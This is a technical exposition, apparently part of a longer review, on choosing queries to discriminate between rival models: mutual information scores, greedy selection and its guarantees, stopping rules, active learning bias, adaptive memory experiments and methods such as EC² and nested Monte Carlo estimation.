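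In another task, the program had to estimate the masses and lengths of a double pendulum by pushing it. DAD seemed to collect slightly more information than ACTION-BED, though the estimates overlap, but DAD's squared error was almost twice as large. But in a search for two hidden signal sources, ALINE, which was trained to maximise information, had a squared error of 0.0021 against 0.0055 for ACTION-BED, though it used about 2.5 times as much computation. ACTION-BED collected more information than any other method in that search when it was trained with a loss that rewards very precise estimates, so some of its success must come from easier training and not only from a better target.

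### When the later use is unknown

Mutual information is still useful despite these results because, as Bernardo noted, investigators often don't know how people will use the answer. A biologist who publishes how a drug binds to an enzyme, for example, can't foresee every decision that will depend on the result. Houlsby and colleagues add that the test inputs may be unknown too, and that the model may have to do well under several losses.

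Huang and colleagues' table supports both this reply and their own proposal. The method that targeted weighted squared error did worse than random choice on ordinary squared error. A specific target helps if it is the right one, but it can hurt performance if the use changes.

Even when the decision is known, valuing one query at a time by its effect on that decision can stop the search too early. Take the earlier case of two candidates with prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a query with "yes" probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. One response never makes the second candidate the more probable, so it has no value to someone who must name the right model. Two responses raise the chance of being right from 0.9 to 0.972. Mutual information is 0.211 bits for the first response, because it includes progress towards changing the decision.

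## How each answer changes the next query

Each response changes the posterior, so the investigator has to score the queries again before choosing the next one. This gives a loop:

1. Score every available query using the current posterior.
2. Ask the query with the highest score.
3. Update the candidates' probabilities with Bayes' rule.
4. Stop if the result is clear enough or the budget has run out. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

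This is greedy selection, which comes close to the best possible plan only under certain conditions.

In the running example, the investigator asks B first. The posterior is then, as before, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 after a "yes", or 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 after a "no". The new scores, in bits, are:

| Query | Before any response | After "yes" to B | After "no" to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
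| C | 0.412 | 0.115 | 0.526 |
| D | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

After a "yes", B is still the best query, because the main remaining doubt is whether M1 is true. C mainly tests M3, which has a probability of only 0.05. After a "no", M1 is unlikely and the main question is whether M2 or M3 is true. B can't distinguish between those two, so the investigator switches to C, whose score is now higher than at the start.

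If the answer to C is "yes", the probabilities become 0.17, 0.75 and 0.08. M2 is now the most probable model and M1 the second most probable, so the investigator needs a query that separates them. B is again the best query, with 0.315 bits compared with 0.181 for C.

These switches happen because the BALD score weights each model by its posterior probability, so it depends mostly on disagreements among the models that are still plausible. Two models that the responses have almost ruled out can disagree completely and still add little to a query's score.

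Adapting the second query to the first answer provides slightly more information here. Asking B and then whichever of B and C is more informative given the answer provides 0.900 bits on average, while asking B and then always C provides 0.852. The difference comes entirely from the cases where the first answer is "yes" and the investigator repeats B.

### Asking the same question twice

A second answer to B is informative only if the noise is independent each time, as in repeated coin tosses. *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri, 2013) assumes this and cites earlier work showing that repeated queries can then reduce the effect of noise. Under the paper's assumptions, a strategy that uses only the current posterior probabilities can also do as well as one that uses the full record of queries and responses.

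Noise can also be fixed for each query. If a file of labels contains a mistake, looking up the same label again returns the same mistake. Once the investigator has seen the answer to B, every candidate predicts that answer with certainty, so B scores zero and the investigator should remove it from the list. After a "yes", the best remaining query is C, with 0.115 bits. The investigator has to keep track of the answered queries as well as the posterior.

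With fixed noise, the investigator may never identify the true model. B and C together provide 0.852 of the 1.5 bits, and D adds very little, so most of the remaining uncertainty is permanent unless new queries become available. With fresh noise, repeating B and C would eventually remove all the remaining uncertainty.

Treating fixed noise as fresh leads to overconfidence. Three "yes" answers to B, counted as independent, raise the odds on M1 against its rivals from even to 729 to 1. If the second and third answers only repeat the first, the correct odds are 9 to 1.

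Repeating a query is also useless if the responses have no noise. Yousefi and colleagues show this for two rival Gaussian-process models. Both models pass exactly through the points already measured, so the scores for telling them apart fall to zero there. If the source does make mistakes and the candidates are deterministic, one wrong label can permanently eliminate the true candidate. Model Selector, a method for finding the best of several trained classifiers, lowers a candidate's probability after a wrong prediction instead of eliminating it.

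### Candidates that are still learning their parameters

If each candidate model has unknown parameters θ, every response leads to two updates. One is within each model, where the parameter values that predicted the response well become more probable:

p(θ | m, x, y) = p(θ | m) × p(y | x, m, θ) / p(y | x, m).

The other update changes the probabilities of the models, using the same Bayes' rule as before. In both updates, p(y | x, m) is the probability of response y to query x under model m, averaged over the model's parameter values. Once the response is known, this average is called the *marginal likelihood*, and the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*.

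A "yes" to query G, from the earlier table with parameters, changes both the probability of each model and the probabilities of the parameter values within it. Under M1, the probability of "yes" is 0.5 if the parameter is low and 0.9 if it is high. Under M2, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5. All four combinations of model and parameter value are equally likely at first, so the marginal likelihood of "yes" is 0.7 under M1 and 0.3 under M2. After a "yes", the probability of M1 rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The probability of the high value rises from 0.5 to 0.64 within M1 and to 0.83 within M2.

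The update within each model can make an uninformative query informative. Query E at first gave no information about which model is true. After the "yes" to G, the average probability of a "yes" to E is 0.63 under M1 and 0.80 under M2, so E now provides 0.022 bits. F is still much better, with 0.456 bits.

For a series of responses, a model's marginal likelihood is the product of its predictions for each one, made after updating on the earlier responses:

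p(y₁, …, yₙ | m) = p(y₁ | m) × p(y₂ | y₁, m) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, m),

where every term also depends on the queries asked. A model gains nothing from having some parameter values that would have fitted the data perfectly, unless it gave those values enough probability beforehand.

Some models are computer simulations with no formula for the probability of a response. *Online simulator-based experimental design for cognitive model selection* (2023) presents BOSMOS, a method for such models. It approximates the likelihoods from simulated data and produces a joint posterior over the models and their parameters.

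### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of queries, which sets the effort in advance but may leave the posterior inconclusive. Naghshvar and colleagues instead stop as soon as one candidate has a posterior probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the acceptable chance of error.

Suppose two candidates are equally likely, and the only query gets a "yes" with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, independently each time. Each answer multiplies or divides the odds by 9. If the investigator stops once either candidate reaches a probability of 0.95, one answer has to occur two more times than the other, which makes the odds 81 to 1. The investigator then names the wrong model 1.2% of the time, after 2.4 queries on average. Always asking three times and going with the majority takes more queries and is wrong 2.8% of the time.

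The threshold rule may use more queries than necessary. It requires the same confidence in every case, whereas a limit on the average error would let the investigator give up early in some hard cases. Naghshvar and colleagues prove a bound on the number of extra queries. For example, suppose the best strategy that stops only at 90% confidence needs 100 queries on average. Then any strategy with a 1% error rate needs at least 90 on average.

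The error rate is also an average over the prior. If the two candidates have prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9, the investigator chooses the first candidate without making any queries. That choice is wrong only 10% of the time overall, but every time the second candidate is true.

The investigator can also stop when the best score is too low to justify another query. A low score can mean that the investigator is nearly certain or that the available queries do little to distinguish the models. If A and D were the only queries, the best score at the start would be 0.007 bits, even though the investigator would still have all 1.5 bits of uncertainty. The investigator should therefore check the posterior as well as the score.

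The program in *Experiment selection for the discrimination of semi-quantitative models of dynamical systems* (Vatcheva, de Jong and colleagues, 2006) stops when one model reaches a cut-off probability, when the experiments run out, or when every model has a probability of zero. A model's probability can fall to zero because each model predicts a range of behavior, and an observation outside that range rules the model out. Ruling out every model is a useful warning that the right one isn't on the list. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives no such warning if every candidate gives every response some probability, because the posterior still adds up to 1.

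They applied the method to four models of how phytoplankton grow in a tank with limited nutrients. Each experiment took several weeks, so it was important to choose experiments well. Researchers had treated the four models as equivalent for practical purposes, but the experiments showed that two of them, the Droop and Caperon–Meyer models, described growth better under a wide range of conditions.

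### Does choosing the data bias the result?

It may seem suspicious to look at the data before deciding what to collect next. For the posterior, it makes no difference. If hᵢ stands for all the queries and responses before the i-th query, the probability of the whole record under model m is the product, over all i, of

p(xᵢ | hᵢ) × p(yᵢ | xᵢ, m).

The first factor is the probability of choosing the query. It depends on the earlier data but not on which model is true, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The posterior is therefore the same as if the investigator had fixed those queries in advance. The probability of stopping cancels for the same reason. This argument fails if the choice of query uses information that isn't in the record, such as a technician's impression of how an experiment is going.

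Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth write in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) that MacKay recognised in 1992 that selection changes the distribution of the data, but dismissed the problem with an argument of this kind, which relies on the *likelihood principle*. They reply that the principle is controversial and that the argument assumes a correct model. If every candidate is wrong, the best one can depend on which inputs matter to the investigator. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) studies the harm when the chosen inputs come to differ from those for which the investigator wants predictions.

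Even with a correct model, a plain average over chosen data is biased. Suppose a classifier correctly labels all 90 easy images in a pool but mislabels 5 of the 10 hard ones, so its true error rate is 5%. If the first image the investigator selects has a 50% chance of being a hard one, the expected error rate on that image is 25%.

The remedy is to give less weight to images that were more likely to be selected. Farquhar and colleagues propose an estimator called LURE for M labels chosen one at a time, without repeats, from a pool of N. If q is the probability with which the investigator chose the m-th example from those left, its error gets the weight

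v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1].

For a single label, the weight is 1/(Nq). Each hard image has a 5% chance of selection, so its weight is 0.2, and the expected weighted error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, which is the true rate. If the investigator chooses uniformly at random or labels the whole pool, every weight is 1.

LURE is unbiased only if every unlabelled example has some chance of being selected. Always taking the query with the highest BALD score violates this condition. Farquhar and colleagues suggest drawing queries with probabilities that increase with the score, or occasionally choosing one at random.

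The weights can also make the estimate more precise. If each example's chance of selection is proportional to the model's error on it, a single label gives the exact average error for the pool, because the example's own error cancels in the weighted result. In practice the investigator has to predict the errors, and bad predictions can make the estimate less precise than random sampling would. This happened on both image datasets in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), where random sampling beat LURE.

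Ashouritaklimi and colleagues reduce the problem with cheap labels from another model. They calculate what the loss on each example would be if the cheap label were correct, and subtract a multiple of its difference from the pool average:

corrected loss = true loss − λ × (loss with cheap label − average loss with cheap labels).

The correction averages zero over the pool, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, however inaccurate the cheap labels are. Accurate cheap labels make the corrected losses vary less. With budgets of up to 500 labels on four regression and two image datasets, the method usually had a lower median error than LURE and random sampling. The main exception was one image dataset, where the version with λ = 1 only matched random sampling. The method also provides confidence intervals that are valid for large samples.

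Removing the bias doesn't always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues found that training with the weights improved linear regression but slightly harmed a neural network with about 80,000 parameters. They attribute the harm to two biases that partly cancel in the neural network. The network fits its training examples too closely, which makes its error look too small, while active learning selects hard examples, which makes the error look too large. The weights correct only the second bias and leave the first in place. This problem doesn't arise when the investigator evaluates a finished model on new data, and Farquhar and colleagues expect the weights to help in most such cases.

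### Adaptive experiments on memory

Cognitive scientists call the loop *adaptive design optimization*. In *Adaptive Design Optimization*, Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues developed a version that uses mutual information to tell models apart. *Toward a New Application of Real-Time Electrophysiology* reproduces their simulated example, which compares two models of how people forget.

Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, then tried the method on real participants. They compared three models of the probability of remembering a word after t seconds:

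- the power model, a(t + 1)⁻ᵇ
- the exponential model, ae⁻ᵇᵗ
- the hyperbolic model, a/(1 + bt).

Participants saw six words, rehearsed them for five seconds, and then read other words aloud for a set delay so that they couldn't keep rehearsing. They then typed the words they remembered. For each participant, the program chose three delays between 1 and 40 seconds. Nine lists at each delay gave 54 chances to remember a word. Each of the four separate experiments had five participants, tested one after another, and the program updated the models and their parameters after each person.

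In every experiment, the models started with equal probabilities, and the first delays were 1, 7 and 12 seconds, where the power model predicted a much steeper decline than the others. In Experiment 2, the first participant's results raised the power model's probability from 0.333 to 0.584. The program then chose delays of 1, 11 and 36 seconds, and the second participant's results raised the power model's probability to 0.911. Experiment 3 began similarly, with the power model's probability at 0.543 after one participant. But the second participant, tested at 1, 9 and 35 seconds, remembered fewer words. The power model's probability fell to 0.098, and the hyperbolic model became the most probable at 0.566.

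The final probabilities were:

| Experiment | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.525 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.886 | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.343 | 0.507 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Cavagnaro and colleagues regard Experiments 2 and 4 as clear support for the power model, and the other two as inconclusive. If all four groups follow the same model, possibly with different parameters, we can combine the experiments by multiplying the probabilities in each column and rescaling. The power model then has a probability above 0.99. But this result depends on the five people in Experiment 4. Without them, the hyperbolic model leads with 0.48, against 0.36 for the power model.

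One likely reason for the conflict is that the participants differed from each other. The program treated the five people in an experiment as if they shared the same parameters, so one person's unusually good or bad memory could look like evidence about the shape of the forgetting curve. Cavagnaro and colleagues suggest testing the same person at every stage, which would also show whether some people forget in a different way. The experiments had no comparison group with fixed delays, so they don't show how many fewer participants the adaptive method needs.

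Sloman and colleagues made that kind of comparison in 1,600 simulated memory experiments designed to estimate the parameters of the power model. Half used adaptive delays, and half used ten fixed delays, each repeated ten times. The adaptive delays gave better estimates for each of four priors, including one that was badly wrong about the population. However, fixed delays with the right prior generally did better than adaptive delays with the wrong one.

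The advantage can disappear when the aim is to identify the model. Unknown parameters can make early responses favor the wrong model, and adaptive selection can make this worse if the prior is wrong about the parameters, because it selects queries where the models' mistaken predictions differ most. Sloman and colleagues found that adaptive selection could settle on the wrong model faster than other designs. The mistake may go uncorrected, because people use adaptive methods when they can't collect much data. Cavagnaro and colleagues reduced this risk by basing their parameter priors on individual participants' results in an earlier, very similar experiment.

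## When choosing one query at a time is good enough

Greedy selection scores every query as if it were the last one. A query that reveals little by itself may make a later query much more informative, but its score doesn't include that benefit. The resulting loss is provably modest for some problems, but for others it grows without limit as the number of possibilities grows.

### The cheapest decision tree

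A full plan specifies the first query, the next query after each possible response, and so on until only one candidate is left. It has the shape of a tree, with a query at each fork and an identified model at the end of each path. If the responses have no noise and the plan takes d(m) queries when m is the true model, its expected cost is

C = Σ p(m) × d(m), summed over the candidates m.

The investigator would like the tree with the lowest C, but finding it is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time and probably none exists. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation for Uniform Decision Tree* (Li, Liang and Mussmann, 2019) credits Hyafil and Rivest with the first proof. If the n candidates have unequal priors, it is also NP-hard to guarantee a tree whose C is within a factor f of the lowest, for any f that grows more slowly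 than log n. With equal priors, researchers have shown this only for factors below 4.

### Generalized binary search

For noise-free yes/no responses, generalized binary search picks the query that divides the remaining probability most evenly between "yes" and "no". Greedy selection by mutual information makes the same choices, because when the candidates are deterministic, a query's BALD score is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which rises as the split becomes more even.

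Li and colleagues point out that greedy rules can select different queries when there are more than two possible responses. Suppose one query splits the probability 50–50 and another splits it 60–20–20. A rule that minimises the largest group that could remain selects the first, while one that maximises mutual information selects the second, which provides 1.37 bits rather than 1.

Binary search can miss the best plan even in a small problem. Suppose eight candidates, numbered 1 to 8, are equally likely, and the investigator can ask whether the true one is

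- between 1 and 4
- between 1 and 5
- 1 or 5
- 2 or 6
- 3 or 7.

The first query splits the candidates four and four, so binary search starts there. Within each group of four, every other query separates at most one candidate from the other three, so the search takes 3.25 queries on average. The best plan starts with "between 1 and 5", which splits the candidates five and three, and takes 3.125 on average. It does better because "1 or 5" then divides the group of five into two and three.

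### Diminishing returns

The loss in that example is only 4%. To prove that the loss stays limited in general, researchers use the idea that a query gains less the more the investigator already knows. Golovin and Krause (2011), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, made this precise. Let ψ be the record of queries and responses so far, and let f(ψ) measure the progress made. The expected gain from query x is

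Δ(x | ψ) = Σ p(y | x, ψ) × [f(ψ with x and y added) − f(ψ)], summed over the responses y.

The measure f is *adaptive submodular* if Δ(x | ψ) ≥ Δ(x | ψ′) whenever the record ψ′ contains everything in ψ. This means the gain from a query never rises as other queries are answered, whatever the responses are.

For binary search, f is the total prior probability of the candidates eliminated so far. Suppose the remaining candidates that predict "yes" have total prior probability a and those that predict "no" have b. A "yes" has probability a/(a + b) and eliminates the candidates that predict "no", which adds b to f. A "no" has probability b/(a + b) and adds a. The expected gain is 2ab/(a + b). Further responses can only reduce a and b, which cannot increase the gain, so f is adaptive submodular.

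Mutual information does not have this property. A query that separates one of ten equally likely candidates from the other nine has a mutual information of 0.469 bits. If responses to other queries first eliminate eight of those nine, its mutual information rises to 1 bit, while its expected eliminated probability falls from 0.18 to 0.1. Both measures rank yes/no queries in the same order at every step, so a proof about eliminated probability also applies to choosing queries greedily by mutual information.

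The argument for a bound goes roughly as follows. Suppose some plan needs k more queries to eliminate all the wrong candidates, whose total probability is R. The gains of its k queries add up to R, so at least one of them gains R/k or more. Because returns diminish, that query would gain at least as much if the investigator asked it now, and the greedy choice does no worse. Each greedy query therefore shrinks the remaining probability by a factor of at least 1 − 1/k. After about k × ln(1/p_min) queries, where p_min is the smallest prior probability, less than p_min remains, so there is no wrong candidate left. This suggests that

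greedy cost ≤ [ln(1/p_min) + 1] × lowest possible cost.

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives this bound for generalized binary search. The corresponding bound is correct when the investigator knows in advance what each query will eliminate. When responses are uncertain, the number of queries depends on the responses received, and the proof is harder. In 2017, Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the general theorem behind the bound. Golovin and Krause then posted a version with the factor squared, but *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) disproved that as a general result too.

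Their counterexample has four hidden bits, each equal to 1 with probability 0.28, and the aim is to get one success at the lowest average cost. Three queries cost 1 each and check bits 1 and 2, bits 3 and 4, and bits 1 and 3, respectively. Each succeeds if either of its bits is 1. A fourth query always succeeds but costs 3.6. The best plan tries the first two queries and then the fourth, at an average cost of 2.50. The first three queries look equally good at the start, so greedy selection may begin with bits 1 and 3, a query that overlaps with both of the others, and the average cost rises to 2.88. Small changes to the costs make this the only greedy choice. But both versions of the theorem imply that greedy selection is optimal here. The example is not about identifying a model, so it does not settle whether the original bound holds for generalized binary search.

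A logarithmic bound still holds. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) proves that with n equally likely candidates, binary search needs at most 4 × [1 + ln(n − 1)] times as many queries as the best plan. For unequal priors, the corrected version of *Adaptive Submodularity* cites separate proofs, by Kosaraju and colleagues and by Dasgupta, of a factor on the order of log(1/p_min). Li and colleagues give another bound, which for equal priors is 6 × log₂ n / log₂ C*, where C* is the number of queries the best plan needs. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, the first bound is a factor of 32. The second is at most 18 and falls to 9 if even the best plan needs 100 queries, so greedy selection has a better guarantee when the problem is hard for every method.

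A bound that depends on p_min is weak if one candidate has a prior probability of one in a billion. Kosaraju and colleagues fixed this by choosing queries as if no candidate had a prior below about 1/n². The candidates affected have a total probability of at most 1/n, and finding any of them takes at most n queries, so the change adds little more than one query to the average number needed. The factor is then of order log n.

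In practice, binary search can do far better than these bounds. Al-Thani and colleagues used it to identify toxins by asking about symptoms, with a database of 415 toxins and 79 symptoms. They filled in unknown symptoms at random and removed toxins that had become identical. In five such versions, each with about 400 toxins, binary search took about 8.7 questions on average. That is almost exactly the minimum for any set of yes/no questions, even questions that don't correspond to a symptom in the database. In five harder versions with only 15 randomly chosen symptoms, the average number of questions was at most 4% above the minimum.

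### Queries that only work together

These guarantees apply when the investigator wants to identify everything that determines the responses. Greedy selection can fail badly when the responses also depend on nuisance parameters and the investigator only needs to identify the model.

Golovin and colleagues give an example where binary search performs badly. In the terms used here, suppose M1 has 99 possible parameter values and M2 has only one, and all 100 combinations of model and parameter are equally likely. There are 100 queries, one for each combination, and each gets a "yes" only if its combination is the true one. The query for M2's only combination reveals the model immediately. But every query splits the combinations 1 to 99, so binary search rates them all equally and may need about 50 queries on average. With n combinations, it can need n/2 times as many queries as the best strategy.

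The obvious correction is to score queries by their information about the model alone, which picks the right query at once in this example. But this rule has a different weakness. Suppose M1 and M2 are equally likely, and a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under either model. Query J reveals the bit. Query K reveals the *exclusive-or* of the bit and the model's identity, which means that it returns the bit if M1 is true and the opposite if M2 is true:

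| True model | Hidden bit | Response to J | Response to K |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each response to J is equally likely under both models, so J alone provides 0 bits about the model, and the same is true of K. But if the two responses match, M1 is true, and if they differ, M2 is true. By the chain rule, the pair provides 0 + 1 = 1 bit, all of it from whichever query comes second.

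A greedy investigator may never discover this. Suppose there is also a query L that gets a "yes" with probability 0.55 under M1 and 0.45 under M2, independently each time it is asked. L is expected to give only 0.007 bits of information, but J and K each score zero, so the investigator asks L. J and K still score zero after each answer, so the investigator keeps asking L and needs about 225 queries on average to be 99% sure of the model, when asking J and K would have identified it with certainty in two.

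Golovin and colleagues built a larger version of this problem, with 1,024 equally likely models and one hidden bit. One query reveals the bit. Ten more each reveal a binary digit of the model's number, scrambled by the bit as in K. Together, these 11 queries always identify the model. Other, slower queries test one model at a time, such as "Is it model 37?". Until the investigator knows the bit, only the slow queries have a positive score, so greedy selection works through the models one by one and takes about 512 queries on average. In general, greedy selection needs on the order of n/log n times as many queries as the best strategy, where n is the number of combinations. The proof covers every greedy rule that depends only on how a response would change the models' probabilities, including rules based on the value of a decision.

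Borth's criterion, the total information about the model and its parameters, would solve this larger problem in 11 queries, because each query halves the remaining combinations. But it fails in the example with 100 combinations, where it amounts to binary search, so neither target is reliable in every problem.

This kind of failure can happen only if responses depend on each other even when the model is known. If each candidate's predictions stay the same whatever the earlier responses were, as for queries A to D, a query worth 0 bits stays at 0, because all the candidates make the same prediction for it. Other queries can't become more valuable on average either, because learning an earlier response doesn't raise the average entropy of a later one, and the noise term stays the same. Query C, for example, falls from 0.412 bits at the start to an average of 0.321 after B, even though a "no"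 to B makes it more valuable.

### Cutting edges between rival models

Golovin and colleagues fix this by measuring progress in a way that gives credit to J and K. Their method, EC² (for "equivalence class edge cutting"), takes every combination of model and parameter and draws an *edge*, or connecting line, between any two that belong to different models. The weight of an edge is the product of the two combinations' prior probabilities. A response cuts an edge if it rules out the combination at either end. The method picks the query expected to cut the most weight, or the most weight per unit of cost if some queries cost more than others. When no edges are left, all the remaining combinations belong to the same model.

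In the exclusive-or example, the four combinations each have a probability of 1/4. Four edges connect M1's two combinations to M2's two, and each has a weight of 1/16. Whether J or K is asked first, any response rules out one combination of each model and so cuts three of the four edges. The second query cuts the last one. The first query therefore gains 3/16 and the second gains 1/16, so returns diminish instead of rising from 0 bits to 1.

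EC² also solves the example with 100 combinations, where every edge connects to M2's only combination. The query about that combination cuts all 99 edges whatever the response, while any other query cuts about two on average.

The edge measure is adaptive submodular, so the earlier kind of argument applies. The original guarantee was a factor of 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1, where p_min is now the smallest probability of any combination. That guarantee relied on the flawed theorem, but Al-Thani and colleagues' theorem covers the same measure and gives a factor of 4 × [1 + 2 ln(1/p_min)]. This limit is loose for small problems, but when all combinations are equally likely, it grows only with the logarithm of their number.

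EC² treats response noise as another unknown. If noise can flip some of the answers, each pattern of flips counts as a separate version of the model, and there are no edges between versions of the same model. If the responses to all the queries could still leave the model uncertain, the method groups the possible sets of responses by the conclusion the investigator would draw from them, and stops when only one conclusion is possible. The difficulty is the number of versions, which exceeds a billion for each model if noise can flip any of 30 yes/no answers.

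### An experiment on theories of risky choice

Golovin and colleagues therefore used a faster approximation, EffECXtive, in their experiment. It chooses the query with the largest expected fall in 1 − Σ p(m)², the quadratic measure of uncertainty described earlier. This measure depends only on the models' probabilities, so EffECXtive doesn't account for the value of J or K either. Their proof about greedy rules applies to it too.

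The aim was to find out which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between gambles:

- *Expected value* theory, in which people care only about the average payoff.
- *Prospect theory*, in which losses weigh more than gains and people distort probabilities.
- A theory from finance in which people weigh the average, spread and skewness of the payoffs.
- *Constant relative risk aversion*, in which each extra dollar matters less the more a person has.

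Each query offered two lotteries that could pay −$10, $0 or $10 with various probabilities, and the person responded by choosing the one they preferred. In the models, choices were noisy, and the probability of choosing the first lottery was 1/(1 + e^(U₂ − U₁)), where U₁ and U₂ are the values the theory assigns to the two lotteries.

The researchers first simulated 1,000 people with known theories and fixed parameters. EffECXtive, the new measure, identified the right theory significantly more often than mutual information, which beat random choice. Maximum-entropy sampling, binary search and the value of information for the final decision all did significantly worse than random choice. The researchers then ran 500 simulations with uncertain parameters, which is more realistic. In these, mutual information did marginally better than EffECXtive, and both still beat random choice.

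Then 11 real people answered 30 questions each, which EffECXtive chose as they went along. To make the choices matter, the researchers paid out one randomly selected lottery per person. Expected value theory fitted seven people best, prospect theory two, and the other theories one each. The first result didn't surprise the researchers, given their participants' quantitative abilities. The experiment shows that the method is fast enough for live use and that people may differ in the theory they follow. It doesn't measure how many questions the method saves, because EffECXtive chose the questions for everyone.

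### Guarantees for noisy responses

If the noise is independent each time a query is asked, the investigator can take a plan designed for noise-free answers and repeat each query until the answer is reliable enough. Li and colleagues cite a method by Kääriäinen that turns a plan of C queries into one with on the order of C × log C × log log C queries. But repeating every query can be wasteful, and Naghshvar and colleagues show that earlier versions of binary search for noisy answers are not optimal in general.

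They propose a different score, the *extrinsic Jensen–Shannon divergence*. It compares each candidate's prediction with the average prediction of the other candidates, leaving the candidate itself out:

EJS(x) = Σ p(m) × D(p(y | x, m) ‖ average prediction of the others), summed over the candidates m.

When an investigator is already confident in one candidate, the BALD score is low because the averaged prediction is nearly the same as that candidate's. In the earlier example with prior probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the BALD score was only 0.025 bits, while EJS is 2.54 bits. EJS therefore still favours queries that test the leading candidate against its rivals. In their simulations, it needed fewer queries than the earlier methods.

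Noise that stays the same when the investigator repeats a query is harder to deal with. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy mutual information can still come close to the best possible result. The guarantee depends on *separability*, which is how well the noisy responses distinguish the underlying ones. With yes/no answers, for instance, separability falls as the chance of a wrong answer approaches one half. When separability is too low, the greedy method fails to select informative queries in some cases. According to Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, the guarantee also requires responses to be independent once the target is known, which rules out the exclusive-or example.

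Chen and colleagues looked for a method that works without this independence. Updating the edge weights of EC² with Bayes' rule is not enough, because it can score an uninformative query above a useful one. In their example, three combinations have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the first two belong to the same model. One query is a fair coin toss, and the other reveals with certainty whether the first combination is true. The coin toss halves the weight of every combination, so each edge loses three quarters of its weight. The coin toss therefore scores 0.18, while the useful query scores 0.112.

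Their method, ECED, rescales the response probabilities in the same way as BALanCe and subtracts an offset so that a query whose response is a pure coin toss scores zero. For yes/no responses whose noise doesn't depend on the true combination, they prove a limit on how many times more queries ECED needs than an optimal plan with a lower error rate. The limit is made up of squared logarithms and a constant that depends on the noise.

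### Planning several queries ahead

The investigator can also score sequences of queries instead of single ones. Looking two queries ahead solves the exclusive-or example, as would scoring J and K together as a batch. In the running example with queries A to D, looking two ahead still selects B, the greedy choice, because starting with B and then choosing the best second query provides 0.900 bits on average, compared with 0.881 when starting with C. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of steps. With 100 yes/no queries, looking three ahead means computing 4 million scores for the last step alone.

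Deep adaptive design (DAD), the 2021 method compared with ACTION-BED above, does this planning before the experiment starts. As Rossa and colleagues explain, training rewards the network for the information from the whole experiment, so the reward for a query like J can include the information it makes possible later. Once trained, the network chooses each query almost instantly, without the greedy loop's scoring and updating. Step-DAD, a 2025 version, continues to train the network during the experiment, using the real responses received so far.

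A trained network has no guarantee like the one for binary search, and training may not find the best plan. In the earlier search for signal sources, ACTION-BED collected more information than the networks trained to maximise it, so those networks must have fallen short of the maximum. An investigator who can simulate experiments well enough to train a network can also run greedy selection on the same simulations and check whether planning ahead gains enough to justify the training.

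## Computing the score and choosing several queries at once

Greedy selection requires a score for every query. With a short list of candidates and a few possible responses, the scores are quick to compute once the investigator has the probability that each candidate assigns to each response. Three candidates, ten responses and 1,000 queries require 30,000 probabilities and some arithmetic. The process is slow only if the probabilities take a long time to produce, for example if each one requires an hour of simulation.

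Models with continuous parameters have too many candidates to list. The investigator can instead draw N candidates from the posterior and apply the BALD formula to them as if they were equally likely. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) shows that this works well if the list of possible responses is finite. The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so four times as many samples halve the typical error. The estimate can't exceed log₂ N bits, the entropy of N equally likely candidates, and on average it is slightly too low. With a single sample it is always zero, because there are no other candidates to disagree with.

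### A logarithm of an average

Responses on a continuous scale, such as reaction rates, are harder to deal with. The investigator can't add up over all of them and has to simulate some instead. The score is then the average, over simulated pairs of a candidate and a response, of

log₂ [p(y | x, m) / p(y | x)].

With only a few candidates, the averaged prediction p(y | x) is a short sum, so the score is still one ordinary average. If there are too many candidates to list, the investigator has to estimate p(y | x) separately for each simulated response by averaging over another sample of candidates, so the score becomes an average of logarithms of averages.

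*Nested Monte Carlo* computes it in the obvious way:

1. Draw a candidate mₙ from the posterior and simulate a response yₙ from it.
2. Draw M more candidates m′ and average the probabilities they give to yₙ.
3. Subtract the logarithm of this average from the logarithm of p(yₙ | x, mₙ).
4. Repeat N times and take the mean.

As a formula, this is

I(x) ≈ (1/N) Σ { log₂ p(yₙ | x, mₙ) − log₂ [(1/M) Σ p(yₙ | x, m′)] },

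where the outer sum runs over the N simulated responses and the inner sum over the M extra candidates.

The estimate is biased upwards when M is small. Because the logarithm curves downwards, underestimating the inner average lowers the logarithm more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The estimated logarithm is therefore too low on average, and subtracting it makes the score too high. Simulating more responses doesn't remove this bias. When Rainforth and colleagues kept M fixed in a test, the estimate converged to the wrong value as N grew.

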